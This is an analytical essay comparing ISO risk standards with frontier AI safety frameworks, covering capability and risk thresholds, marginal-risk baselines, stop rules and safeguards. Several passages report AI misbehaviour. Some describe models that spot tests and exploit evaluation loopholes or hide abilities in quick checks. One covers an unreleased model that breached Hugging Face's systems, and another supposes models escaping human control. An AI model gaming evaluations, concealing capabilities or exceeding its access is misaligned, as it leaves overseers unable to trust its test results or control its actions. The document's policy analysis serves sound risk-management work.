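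Grant Purdy, who helped to write ISO 31000, defended it in *ISO 31000:2009—Setting a New Standard for Risk Management* (2010). He argued that it gave people in very different fields one vocabulary and one process for managing risk. This is a real benefit, because a hospital and a bank can both ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and what they should do about it, even though they can't share a numerical limit. Purdy's defence is strongest for an organisation managing its own affairs, which may not need much more than a sensible list of questions.

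In *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields* (2019), Terje Aven and Marja Ylönen worry more broadly that standards such as ISO 31000 have become influential enough to hold back the scientific study of risk. National standards bodies can reasonably vote on what a word will mean, but a vote can't establish that defining risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" is a good way to think about a burst dam.

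### Do "interested parties" bring the public in?

A defender of the ISO standards could reply that they already consider the public. In ISO 31000, a stakeholder, or "interested party", is anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected by it, so everyone in the town qualifies. According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly includes affected communities and society at large. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of impacts on individuals and societies.

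This reply is right about finding risks. The company's engineers may know everything about the dam without knowing that the campsite below it fills up every August. If they ask the residents, they will learn that a summer flood would kill more people than they thought.

The reply is much weaker on the limit. Suppose the residents ask for a chance of flooding no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year. ISO says stakeholders' views should be "considered", and describes consultation as feedback that participants expect to help shape decisions. The company could record the request, explain that the work would be too expensive and keep the chance at 1 in 1,000, having consulted the town without making it any safer. European critics of organisation-centred standards have a similar worry.

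Consultation is harder still for frontier AI. The residents of one valley can fit into a hall, but the people a pandemic could kill include billions who have never used the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or underused, despite evidence that involving them leads to fairer framing of problems.

Some proposals would let the public help set the risk thresholds, for instance through panels drawn from different groups. A developer could include such a panel in its ISO process and promise to accept the panel's limit. That would give some outsiders a say in how much risk is acceptable. But the developer could withdraw the promise in the next version of its policy unless a law or contract bound it to comply.

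## Can one ISO risk process hold both properties and capability thresholds?

A supermarket can enter a minimum fairness ratio in its ISO process as a risk criterion, and an aircraft manufacturer can do the same with the FAA's limit. A frontier developer that wanted to enter a capability threshold would first have to translate its safety framework into ISO's terms. Most of the translation is easy, but estimating the size of the risk is hard because nobody can derive a likelihood from a capability threshold.

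### A frontier rule in ISO terms

OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks is a good test because OpenAI had to apply it to a new model, Astra, in 2026. The company's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

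In ISO's terms, the threat scenario is the identified risk. For example, someone might use the model to break into a power company's computers and black out a city. In an ISO risk entry, the model's hacking ability would be the source, the break-in the event and the blackout the consequence.

The capability threshold is the risk criterion, and OpenAI set it in advance, as ISO recommends. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

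The capability tests are the risk analysis step. After preliminary tests in August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It ran more tests and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

Such tests are less reliable than the supermarket's tests of its hiring tool, which scores an old application the same way whether or not anyone is checking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

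The safeguards are the risk treatment. For Astra, they included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists the company's main methods as aligning the model (training it to behave as intended), sandboxing it in a closed computing environment, blocking misuse and monitoring what it does. All of these measures modify the risk in ISO's sense.

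The release decision is an evaluation, ISO's word for comparing the results of a risk analysis with the risk criteria. OpenAI evaluates twice, first comparing test results with the capability threshold and then, after adding safeguards, considering whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Google DeepMind (2025) also includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its description of how it assesses risk.

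So every part of the rule has a place in the ISO process, although "sufficiently minimized" is a very loose criterion for the residual risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of document much more fully, but the cyber rule is enough to show that the steps are compatible.

### Two rows in one risk register

Organisations commonly record the risks they identify in a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should also document the assumptions behind each entry, how the organisation found the risk, and what has changed since the last version. As an invented example, suppose a developer keeps one register for a general-purpose model and enters two risks in it.

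| | Discriminatory output | Help with a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The model writes weaker job references for women than for men | The model helps a novice past a step at which he would have failed |
| People harmed | The women who need references | Potentially anyone |
| Analysis | Compare 10,000 pairs of references that differ only in the person's name | Test the model's answers to hard biology questions, and how much they help novices |
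| Criterion | Readers rate the women's references no more than 2% lower | The model can't give a novice clear instructions for making a dangerous pathogen |
| Treatment | Retrain the model, then repeat the comparison | Block dangerous requests, monitor users, protect the weights |
| Evidence after release | Thousands of references a month | Perhaps none until an attack |
| If the model fails | Correct it and warn customers meanwhile | Hold back the release |

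The register can hold both entries. One team can then check that each risk has an owner, a test and a next review date, and the developer is less likely to forget one risk while worrying about the other. But the entries record different kinds of fact. The comparison of references comes close to measuring the harm itself, since a woman with a weaker reference is already worse off. The biology test measures only one of several things that must happen before anyone gets hurt. Someone also has to want to attack, choose this model, get past its safeguards and succeed at everything the model can't help with.

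The difference causes a problem when the developer ranks the two risks. A common method scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Weaker references are nearly certain and do moderate harm, so they score 5 × 2 = 10. A biological attack is very unlikely but catastrophic, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. The developer would conclude that weaker references are twice as urgent as a biological attack.

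The scale produces this result because its top score is only two and a half times the score for a weak reference, while an attack that killed a million people would be far more than two and a half times as bad. ISO doesn't require anyone to multiply scores like this. The developer could use estimates of actual harm instead, but it would need a likelihood for the biological risk, and it can't get one from its capability test.

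### Why a capability is only a proxy for risk

A model that can give clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen poses a small risk if the only copy is on an offline computer in a locked room. The risk is much larger if anyone can download the model, even though its capability is the same.

Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, but object that these thresholds often leave out circumstances such as who might attack and what defences exist. They say safeguards are then harder to justify, because the developer hasn't tied them to a concrete path to harm. A developer could know that its model had crossed a threshold without knowing whether blocking 90% of dangerous requests was enough.

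A hypothetical calculation shows what is missing. Suppose people attempt a certain kind of biological attack twenty times a year, and each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a new model raises the chance of success to 0.2%, the expected number rises by 0.03 to 0.04 a year.

The developer then adds safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk, which leaves 0.003 attacks a year. Suppose the developer, or preferably a regulator, has limited what any model may add to 0.0001 attacks a year. The residual risk is then thirty times the limit, and the safeguards would have to remove about 99.7% of the added risk to meet it.

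Now suppose the number of attempts doubles to forty a year. The model adds 0.06 attacks without safeguards and 0.006 with them, so the risk has doubled. The safeguards would have to remove more than 99.8% of the added risk to meet the limit. The model hasn't changed, so a capability test would give the same result. A developer that relied on the capability threshold alone would have no reason to strengthen its safeguards.

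### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

The limit of 0.0001 is a risk threshold because it caps the likelihood of a given kind of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They think such thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to evaluate reliably.

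They therefore recommend a compromise in which a company defines risk thresholds, uses them to help set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. They also want regulators to explore risk thresholds, because they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should arguably have a more direct role.

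In the invented example, the developer would work backwards from its limit of 0.0001 added attacks a year to a capability threshold. With twenty attempts a year, the model must not raise the chance of success by more than 0.0005 percentage points per attempt. If the safeguards remove 90% of the increase, the increase before safeguards can be ten times as large, taking the chance from 0.05% to 0.055%. The developer would ask experts what a model would have to be able to do to help that much, and set the capability threshold there. If the number of attempts doubled, it would have to lower the threshold or build better safeguards.

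This method requires the developer to explain its choice of threshold. Critics could dispute the twenty attempts or the 90%, but they would find it hard to dispute "PhD level proficiency in biology" because nobody outside the company knows what risk the phrase stands for. The method would also let the developer measure the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens in a common unit, if it could compare the harm they do.

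One objection is that nobody could measure a rise from 0.05% to 0.055%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need over three million would-be attackers in each of two groups, one with the model and one without. Even a rise to 0.2% would take nearly nine thousand in each. Researchers can study each stage of an attack separately, but they would still have to guess how the stages combine and how many people will try.

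The case for capability thresholds is that risk from frontier AI is hard to estimate directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds, based on the computing power used to train a model, are easy to check but crude, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The Forum would use them at best as a first filter. Risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but there is little historical data on frontier AI, it may fail in new ways, and its interactions with society are hard to model. Capability thresholds fall between compute and risk thresholds, and the Forum calls them an "effective compromise". It also describes outcome-based thresholds, such as Meta's, which start from an intolerable outcome instead of an ability.

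The Forum is right that a developer can test an ability today but can't count future terrorists. A capability threshold also lets a company act before it understands the risk well. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A company with only a risk threshold might have spent those weeks debating the probability of harm.

This defence supports measuring capabilities, but it doesn't support choosing the threshold without any estimate of risk. A company that calls a capability too dangerous without safeguards has already made a judgment about likelihood and harm, even if it has never written that judgment down. A very rough estimate can be good enough. If there were anywhere from two to two hundred attempts a year in the example, the risk left after 90% safeguards would be between 0.0003 and 0.03. Even the lower end of that range is three times the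 limit, so the developer would know that its safeguards were inadequate.

An estimate can also be worse than none, because a developer that wanted to release its model could make the risk look ten times smaller by assuming two attempts instead of twenty. An outsider would struggle to prove the developer wrong. This is a good reason to keep the capability threshold as the working rule and to publish the underlying assumptions.

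Koessler and colleagues' compromise fits ISO's process well. The risk threshold would be the criterion, and the capability threshold would be a practical test of whether the model might exceed that criterion. The compromise does not provide numbers for these thresholds, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

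### How a moving baseline hides a rising risk

The limit in the example applies only to marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds. Without any AI, the world already faced 0.01 attacks a year, a hundred times the limit, and it would be unfair to blame the developer for those. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than absolute risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

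The answer depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several: what people can do without AI, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes only two, the world without modern AI systems and the world with the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers do not consistently specify which they use.

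Suppose each new model in the example adds 0.00009 attacks a year, after safeguards, compared with the best model already on the market. That is just under the limit, so the developer can release the model. If ten developers each release three such models in a year, together they add 0.0027 attacks a year, which is 27 times the limit, even though every release passes. The second release would have failed if the models were compared with a fixed baseline from before the first one.

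The same thing can happen when rules are set relative to the frontier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* defends using marginal risk to assess models whose weights anyone can download, arguing that a model adds little danger if it only copies what is already cheap and easy to get. It recommends the strictest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. This is a reasonable way to assign a limited number of auditors, but the best closed models keep improving. A model that would need an outside audit this year might count as "well below the frontier" in two years, although it would be just as capable of helping someone make a pathogen. The framework acknowledges that comparing baselines at release doesn't establish how much harm an open model could do later.

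By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frontier safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. A developer might argue that weakening its own safeguards makes no difference if a rival's unprotected model can already help a terrorist. This argument assumes that the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both models together, but he may well just use the most famous one.

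The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second such model harms more people. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%, and possibly higher if they help each other.

The developer would also need to know that its rival's model really was as capable and less protected. That is hard to judge from outside, when Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. (Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway.)

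A deeper problem is that, even if every company measured perfectly, each one's marginal risk could be small while the total risk was high. In the discussion of a forum post called *marginal risk is bs*, one participant suggests that a single developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, since there are three to ten frontier developers. Another disagrees, and imagines three developers who are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and if one developer shuts down, it falls only to 96%. Each of the three could truthfully say that it adds about 3 percentage points to the risk, roughly a thirtieth of the total, even though a disaster is almost certain.

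Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two is enough to give him cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill even without that mine's dust. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all the operators liable.

Older industries also compare risks. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, so the risks from AI are more likely to add up.

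Marginal risk is still the right measure when a single developer wants to know what difference its release would make, but it shouldn't be used to decide how much risk the public should accept from all developers together. ISO's process can use a fixed baseline as easily as a moving one, and a careful developer would report its results against both. Even then, each developer runs its own process and keeps its own risk register, so no register contains the total risk from all developers.

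### Trade-offs and stop rules

Many organisations use a weighted score to trade one quality off against another. Suppose a developer gives its model 90 out of 100 for usefulness, 85 for fairness, 80 for robustness and 10 for biological safety. The average is about 66. If the pass mark is 60, the developer releases a model that can help make a pathogen, because the other three scores offset the low one for biological safety.

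A capability threshold should work as a veto, so that no fairness score can make up for the danger until the safeguards are adequate. ISO allows an organisation to choose weighted scores or a veto. ALARP, the method from the dam example, combines the two. A developer could place a model with a dangerous capability and weak safeguards in the intolerable top band, and trade off fairness and robustness only among models in lower bands.

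In practice, the frontier frameworks also weigh benefits alongside their stop rules. Meta considers a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, as long as the model is below the critical threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company adjust its recommended security levels if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. A developer that copied either rule into its ISO process would conform to both the standard and its own framework, but would still have a way around the veto.

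### Improvement and halting

ISO/IEC 42001 relies mainly on organizations correcting problems after they find them. The supermarket chain, for example, could keep using its hiring tool while it dealt with the missed checks. A halt is meant for harms that are too serious for a developer to learn from only after they happen.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two reasons for stronger safeguards: early evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A separate, unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of another kind on hold, and paused many projects related to Astra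 or cyberattacks until they met a tougher security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" in the meantime.

ISO's process can describe this halt. OpenAI avoided the risk while it prepared a treatment, and resumed work once it had met its criterion. Nothing in ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 42001 would have required it to stop. If OpenAI had written in its management system that it would monitor such projects more closely and carry on, an auditor could have checked only that it did monitor them.

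The Hugging Face breach also shows that a release decision can come too late, because a model that nobody outside the company could use had already done damage outside it. The developer has to evaluate the risk before training, during training and before its own staff use the model, as well as before release. OpenAI's Critical rule covers development for this reason. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for each stage of a system's life, so a developer could add a capability test at each stage, but the standard doesn't specify at which stages the developer must be ready to stop.

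Revising the rules is harder to reconcile with a halt. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. It described the changes as tougher, and the case for updating rules written before anyone had seen such models is strong. But a company could also raise a threshold just as its model reached it, and call that continual improvement. A simple safeguard would be to judge each model by the criteria in force when its tests began, unless the new ones are stricter.

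### A model with no single intended use

The supermarket knows what its hiring tool is for, so it can choose a measure of fairness that suits job applications. ISO's process relies heavily on such knowledge when an organisation sets the scope of its risk management. A general-purpose model might be used to write job references or plan chemistry lessons, and its developer can't list every use in advance. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

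This is a bigger problem for the discrimination row than for capability thresholds. A developer can test whether a model is able to help with a pathogen without knowing what its customers intend to do with the model. But it can't say in general whether the model is fair, because the right measure for references may be wrong for loans or medical advice. Businesses that use the model, such as the supermarket, therefore have to do much of the work of assessing fairness, and they need information from the developer to do it. Developers could pass on some of this information through ISO/IEC 42001's controls on suppliers and customers. These controls work less well when one company is both developer and provider, or when a customer retrains the model and becomes a kind of developer too.

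Capability tests still have this problem to some extent, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A model that fails a hacking test by itself might pass once a customer gives it a web browser and a program for finding software flaws. The developer has to test the model with the tools users are likely to add, and test it again when better tools appear.

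Capability thresholds are also a poor substitute for work on fairness. Ziosi and colleagues note that they don't suit risks that performance tests alone can't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. For example, a model can write worse references for women than for men without having any advanced capabilities.

### How much of it fits

A developer could run the discrimination row and the biological row through the same ISO steps, with one system of records, one set of managers to approve the residual risk, and one review schedule. This would probably be better than keeping the frontier framework in a separate document that only the safety team reads, if only because an internal auditor could then ask whether the capability tests had taken place.

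The biological row would need extra rules that ISO permits but does not require. The developer would have to treat the capability threshold as a veto, derive it from a published estimate of risk, and report that risk against both a fixed and a moving baseline. It would also have to set fixed points during development at which work stops if the safeguards aren't ready, and it could not loosen a criterion for a model that is about to fail it.

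Better rules inside one company can't make the likelihood of a biological attack as measurable as the gap between men's and women's references, so for now the two rows in its risk register can't share a reliable scale. Such rules also can't deal with the combined risk from all developers. Someone outside the companies would have to add up the entries from every register and decide when the total was too high, and the ISO standards don't assign that job to anyone.

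## What do frontier frameworks and risk-management standards each lack?

A developer that applied the ISO process to its capability thresholds would soon lack guidance. Its own framework may not explain what a test score implies about the chance of an attack, and ISO 31000 doesn't explain when a worrying score calls for a deeper test. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi et al., October 2025) compares both kinds of document stage by stage to look for gaps in each that the other could fill.

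### How the comparison worked

Twenty-three people from universities, AI safety groups and standards organisations wrote the comparison. They chose the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because these were among the most established, and they say the choice is not a judgment of quality. They compared these frameworks with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51, and took some points from ISO 14971, the medical-device risk-management standard.

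This evidence comes from published documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. Outsiders can't check a practice that its framework leaves out, even if the company follows it.

Ziosi and colleagues left ISO/IEC 42001 out of their detailed analysis because it covers how an organisation runs all its processes, not only how it manages risk. This kept the work manageable but made the ISO standards look slightly weaker than they are. In the comparison, ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 have nothing explicit about reporting serious incidents, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic both have procedures for it. But ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on incidents and another on how people can report concerns.

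Some of the company details are also out of date. The comparison used version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 3.0. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own. By contrast, ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve, so a developer that updated its tests only when a new edition came out would miss several generations of models.

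### Responsibility, money and outside testers

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body, such as a board, responsible for overseeing it. Frontier frameworks name particular people and committees. At Anthropic, for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether some measures were sufficient, and shared their plans with the board.

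The standards also stress that management must provide enough resources for the work, but most of the frameworks are vague about this or omit it. If a company promises to test every new model for biological risk, but employs only three people who know how and finishes a new model every month, the tests will probably get shorter. Nobody reading the framework would know, because it didn't specify the number of testers.

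The frontier frameworks go further than the standards on outside testing. ISO 31000 recommends consulting people outside the organisation, but this can mean only asking for their opinions. OpenAI's framework provides for third parties to evaluate its models and stress-test its safeguards, which the standards rarely mention. The frameworks differ a lot in what triggers outside involvement and how far it goes, so Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to specify both in advance.

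### Risks that aren't on the list

The frameworks mostly begin with a list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas ISO 31000 begins with a procedure for finding them. The organisation looks for sources of risk, possible events and the people they might affect, and considers how reliable its information is. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their risk assessments as "holistic", but Ziosi and colleagues couldn't find a clear explanation of what that means in practice. Meta came closest to a real search, using threat scenarios and workshops with outside experts to look for new dangers.

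A company that works only from a list of dangers won't find one that nobody has thought of yet, but it won't overlook those on the list. ISO 31000 has no such list, so a developer could follow it in good faith, discuss the quality of its training data at length, and never ask whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

The companion standards on techniques don't fill this gap. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, engineers go through a chemical plant part by part and ask what would happen if a pipe had too much flow, too little or none. They can do this because they know what each pipe is for. Nobody has a comparable understanding of what each part of a language model does, and there has been little research on how well such methods would work for frontier AI.

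### From a test score to a risk

Suppose a model gets 70% on a virology test and completes 40% of the tasks in a laboratory-planning exercise, while a panel of experts thinks an attack unlikely. What is the risk? A company's framework will usually describe the tests, but Ziosi and colleagues found that it often leaves unclear how the company combines several results or turns them into a likelihood and a severity. (A capability is in any case only a proxy for risk.)

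The levels within a framework have the same problem. OpenAI used "High" and "Critical" for several kinds of danger, and Anthropic used numbered levels loosely modelled on US biosafety levels. It is unclear whether the same level represents the same risk in each domain. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to keep its measurements consistent and how to deal with risks that combine or follow one another.

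The frameworks include a useful step that the standards lack, a preliminary assessment to decide whether a deeper one is needed. Microsoft first looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and carried out a deeper assessment only if it found them. Anthropic also started with a preliminary assessment. This makes sense when a quiz takes an afternoon and a trial with human participants takes months. Guide 51 describes risk analysis in some detail but has no such first step. The method depends on the quick test being reliable, because if a model hides its ability in the quiz, the trial will never be run.

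AI companies could quite easily copy a rule from ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. A manufacturer that wants to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device must first work out systematically how the differences might create hazards. For example, a new insulin pump might differ from the old one only in its battery, but that battery might overheat. Meta used comparable models to decide which tests to run, and Anthropic tested more fully when a model was notably more capable than earlier ones. Neither company made clear whether it examined the differences in this way.

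### Two meanings of "evaluation"

AI researchers call the virology test a model evaluation. In ISO's vocabulary, the test is part of risk analysis. Risk evaluation comes afterwards, when the organisation decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that people can easily confuse the two meanings of "evaluation". If a developer announces that it has "evaluated the biological risk", an AI researcher will assume that it ran some tests, while a nuclear engineer might assume that somebody has judged the risk tolerable. An auditor who knew only ISO's terms could find test results and record the risk evaluation as complete, although nobody had yet decided whether the risk was tolerable.

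"Threat modelling" has a similar problem. In cybersecurity it traditionally means working out who might attack a system, but frontier AI developers sometimes use it to mean working out what harm their own system might do to others.

The frameworks are more specific than the standards about what should follow a risk evaluation. Meta tied its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. ISO 31000 lists more options, including doing nothing, and leaves the choice open. But the frameworks rarely explain how decision-makers compare the evidence with the thresholds. Guide 51 calls for evaluating a risk both before and after adding safeguards, and only some frameworks, such as Microsoft's, clearly distinguished the two.

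### Choosing safeguards

The standards require or recommend a treatment plan that justifies each measure and explains how the organisation will carry it out. The frameworks list safeguards that a company may use but seldom explain how the company would put them in place. OpenAI was an exception because it published a procedure for choosing safeguards and deciding whether they are sufficient.

ISO/IEC 23894 offers little to a developer that needs a safeguard. It rarely mentions measures specific to frontier AI, such as filtering out attempts at misuse or releasing a model in stages to give the outside world time to prepare. ISO 31000's advice to remove the source of a risk is sound, but a developer would still have to work out how to remove knowledge of pathogens from a model.

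*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score is 18%. A company with that score could triple it by matching the best company on every criterion, but would still reach only 54%.

The low scores partly reflect who chose the criteria. They come from a proposal by Simeon Campos and others to run frontier AI like an established high-risk industry. Campos also co-wrote the Oxford comparison, so the two studies are not fully independent. A company that rejected this approach would score badly, but it would have to explain why the public should accept less assurance from AI developers than from nuclear operators.

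### Why the gaps persist

Frontier frameworks and risk-management standards can't fill all their gaps by copying from each other, because some gaps have no known solution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, which Oxford first posted in February 2026, covers these harder cases. It reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and lists the questions that remain open. Most are sorted into three types: scientists disagree on the answer, frontier AI doesn't fit established risk management, or companies aren't properly following agreed practices. The paper deliberately offers no solutions, but it suggests who should work on each question.

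One scientific question is how to make the effects of "machine unlearning" last. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model. Ziosi and colleagues report that it suppresses the ability in most situations, but a determined attacker can easily restore it. A developer that believed the ability was gone might release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

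Researchers also disagree about how much access outside testers need. Testers who can examine the model's inner workings find more risks than those who can only send prompts and read the answers, but the developer then has to worry about leaks and theft.

The poor fit between frontier AI and risk-management standards is clearest in Guide 51's ranking of safe design above guards and instructions. A toymaker can design a toy with no small parts. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a model that never learned anything about pathogens, which developers can try to build by filtering its training data. Early evidence suggests that filtering may work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers therefore can't assume, as toymakers can, that safe design will be the most effective measure.

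Safety cases are another example, because AI developers lack the fairly complete list of hazards that a nuclear operator can use to argue that its plant is safe. An AI developer's safety case would cover only the hazards it knows about, and a persuasive one might make people too confident about the hazards it leaves out.

Other mismatches arise because developers usually test safeguards on short exchanges, but some harms build up over months. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave him harmful advice. The conversations were spread over many separate chats, so a test of any one of them might have missed the pattern.

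Some gaps come from poor implementation. In many early AI audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Developers also often set thresholds without a safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous at 60% on some test, a careful company would act at perhaps 50%, because the test might understate what the model can do.

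The paper lists 39 problems. It labels 18 as misfits, 12 as poor implementation and 8 as a lack of scientific consensus, and leaves one unlabelled. None of the ten problems in the planning stage, where an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria, is labelled as a lack of consensus. This suggests that companies could improve their planning a good deal without waiting for researchers.

However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage may have few listed problems because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to describe what is wrong. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports into one estimate of risk is labelled a misfit, but it sounds at least as much like a scientific problem.

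### Guide 51 or ISO 31000?

Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the stages from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but prefer Guide 51 for their content. They argue that Guide 51 gives more targeted guidance when the main aim is to protect human life and physical integrity, as they think it is for frontier AI. This is clearly right for biological weapons, because Guide 51 counts deaths as harm whether or not preventing them is one of the company's objectives.

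Guide 51's definition is less helpful for discrimination. A woman whose job reference is weaker than a man's has been wronged, but the wrong is hard to describe as an injury or as damage to property. Under ISO 31000, the developer can make fairness an objective and treat the weaker reference as an effect on it. A developer that keeps both risks in one register might do best to use Guide 51's definition for the first and ISO 31000's for discrimination, as long as it states in each entry which definition it used.

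### Companies that already score risk the ordinary way

Some companies' frontier documents look much more like ordinary corporate risk management than Anthropic's or OpenAI's do. They show what can happen to catastrophic risks when a company scores them alongside its other risks.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes the method used at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which said at the time that it was not developing frontier models. NVIDIA first scores a model from 1 to 5 on each of intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score becomes the model's category. A frontier model goes into category 5, so it needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own ethics committee. Ordinary safeguards can't lower the category, but restricting the model to a narrower use can.

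The detailed assessment then gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying three numbers: its frequency, its severity, and how hard it is to detect plus how hard it is to predict. Severity is only how long the hazard lasts plus how fast it arrives, and the formula does not include how many people it harms.

The first of two hypothetical hazards is a writing assistant that often deletes a pupil's homework, permanently and without warning. The second is a very unlikely pandemic that gets the worst possible score on everything except frequency.

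| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + speed of onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted homework | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 40 |
| Pandemic | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |

The homework scores two and a half times as high as the pandemic. No hazard with a very low probability can score more than 16, however many people it would kill. NVIDIA's sample entry for disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after them. (No combination of the permitted marks gives exactly 49, so the entry is presumably just an illustration.)

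Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score of a single risk provides little insight, and that comparing risks across models and types is far more valuable. NVIDIA's system goes wrong in that comparison. NVIDIA lists both chemical and biological weapons and large-scale discrimination as hazards of frontier models, so both kinds of risk enter its system. The first stage keeps the catastrophic risk on the list, but the second could rank it near the bottom.

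Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, keeps catastrophic risks out of its main assessment. Cohere (2025) rates the likelihood and severity of harms where its customers use its models. It rates discrimination by a tool that summarises CVs high on both. It rates malware high to very high for severity but low for likelihood, reasoning that businesses usually control what their staff do with such tools. Cohere says a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

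Cohere describes other developers' capability thresholds but prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It objected that research on biological risk didn't cover the whole chain of events leading to an attack and didn't systematically compare language models with the internet. Those criticisms were fair in February 2025, but weak evidence about a possible catastrophe is a reason to record the uncertainty and investigate further, as ISO 31000 would suggest. The case for setting cyberattacks aside also became much weaker once OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

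Cohere's "bright line" for releasing a model is that tests show no significant regression from the previous version. This is a useful check that safeguards haven't got worse, but it doesn't show whether the new model needs better ones. Suppose the old and new models both refuse 98 out of 100 requests for malware. If the two programs the old model writes barely run, and the two the new model writes can shut down a hospital, the new model is much more dangerous but still passes.

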